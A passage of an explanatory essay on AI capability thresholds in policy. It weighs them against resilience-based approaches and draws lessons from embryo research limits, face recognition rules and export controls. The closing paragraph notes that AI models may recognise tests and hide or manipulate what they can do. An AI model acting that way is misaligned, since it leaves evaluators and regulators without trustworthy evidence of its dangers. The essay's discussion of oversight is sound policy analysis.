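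Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests supports his point about measurement. But a threshold does not have to settle the question by itself. A law could require developers to treat an unclear result as a reason to add safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025. SB 53, which California passed a few months after his essay, combines the two approaches by requiring transparency and making large developers publish and follow their own thresholds.

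In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers cannot estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base strict limits on it. They recommend that governments instead build resilience by preparing society to withstand many kinds of harm, for instance by improving cyberdefense. They also expect restrictions on access to models to be hard to maintain.

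Resilience is a good hedge against a bad forecast, but it takes time to build. Mythos shows how a threshold can provide that time, because organizations could look for flaws in their software before a similar model became public. That head start lasted nine weeks, and it depended on Anthropic noticing the danger before release. Resilience also helps less with harm that can't be repaired.

### What do the older cases suggest?

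New methods can fall outside an existing definition, as embryo models fell outside Britain's definition of an embryo. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that finds and exploits flaws "without human intervention." A model that needed a little human help but let one mediocre hacker do the work of fifty experts might not meet that part of the definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised a similar objection in 2025 to the lower High threshold.

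Tests also become outdated. The best face recognition programs had already met Virginia's 98 percent requirement when the state adopted it. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing test of hacking ability, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, partly because Astra might have seen the older ones during training.

The baseline for judging danger can also shift. If companies compare each model with those already on sale, a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk without any one step looking serious. OpenAI's 2025 exception for models similar to a rival's has this weakness. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons avoids it by comparing what a team could do with a model to what it could have done with the best models of 2023.

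British researchers cannot culture embryos past day 14 unless Parliament changes the law, but an AI company can change its own threshold. Some changes are improvements, and a policy as hard to change as the embryo limit would leave bad definitions in force for years. A reasonable compromise would let companies propose changes but require an outside body to approve any that weaken a safeguard.

Unlike the computers covered by older export controls, an AI model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Anthropic's policy already warns that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A low test score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a low MTOPS rating was that a computer was slow, and testers also need to see how a model behaves in ordinary work. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks at Anthropic, access close to that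 of its own risk staff, and the freedom to publish what they find.
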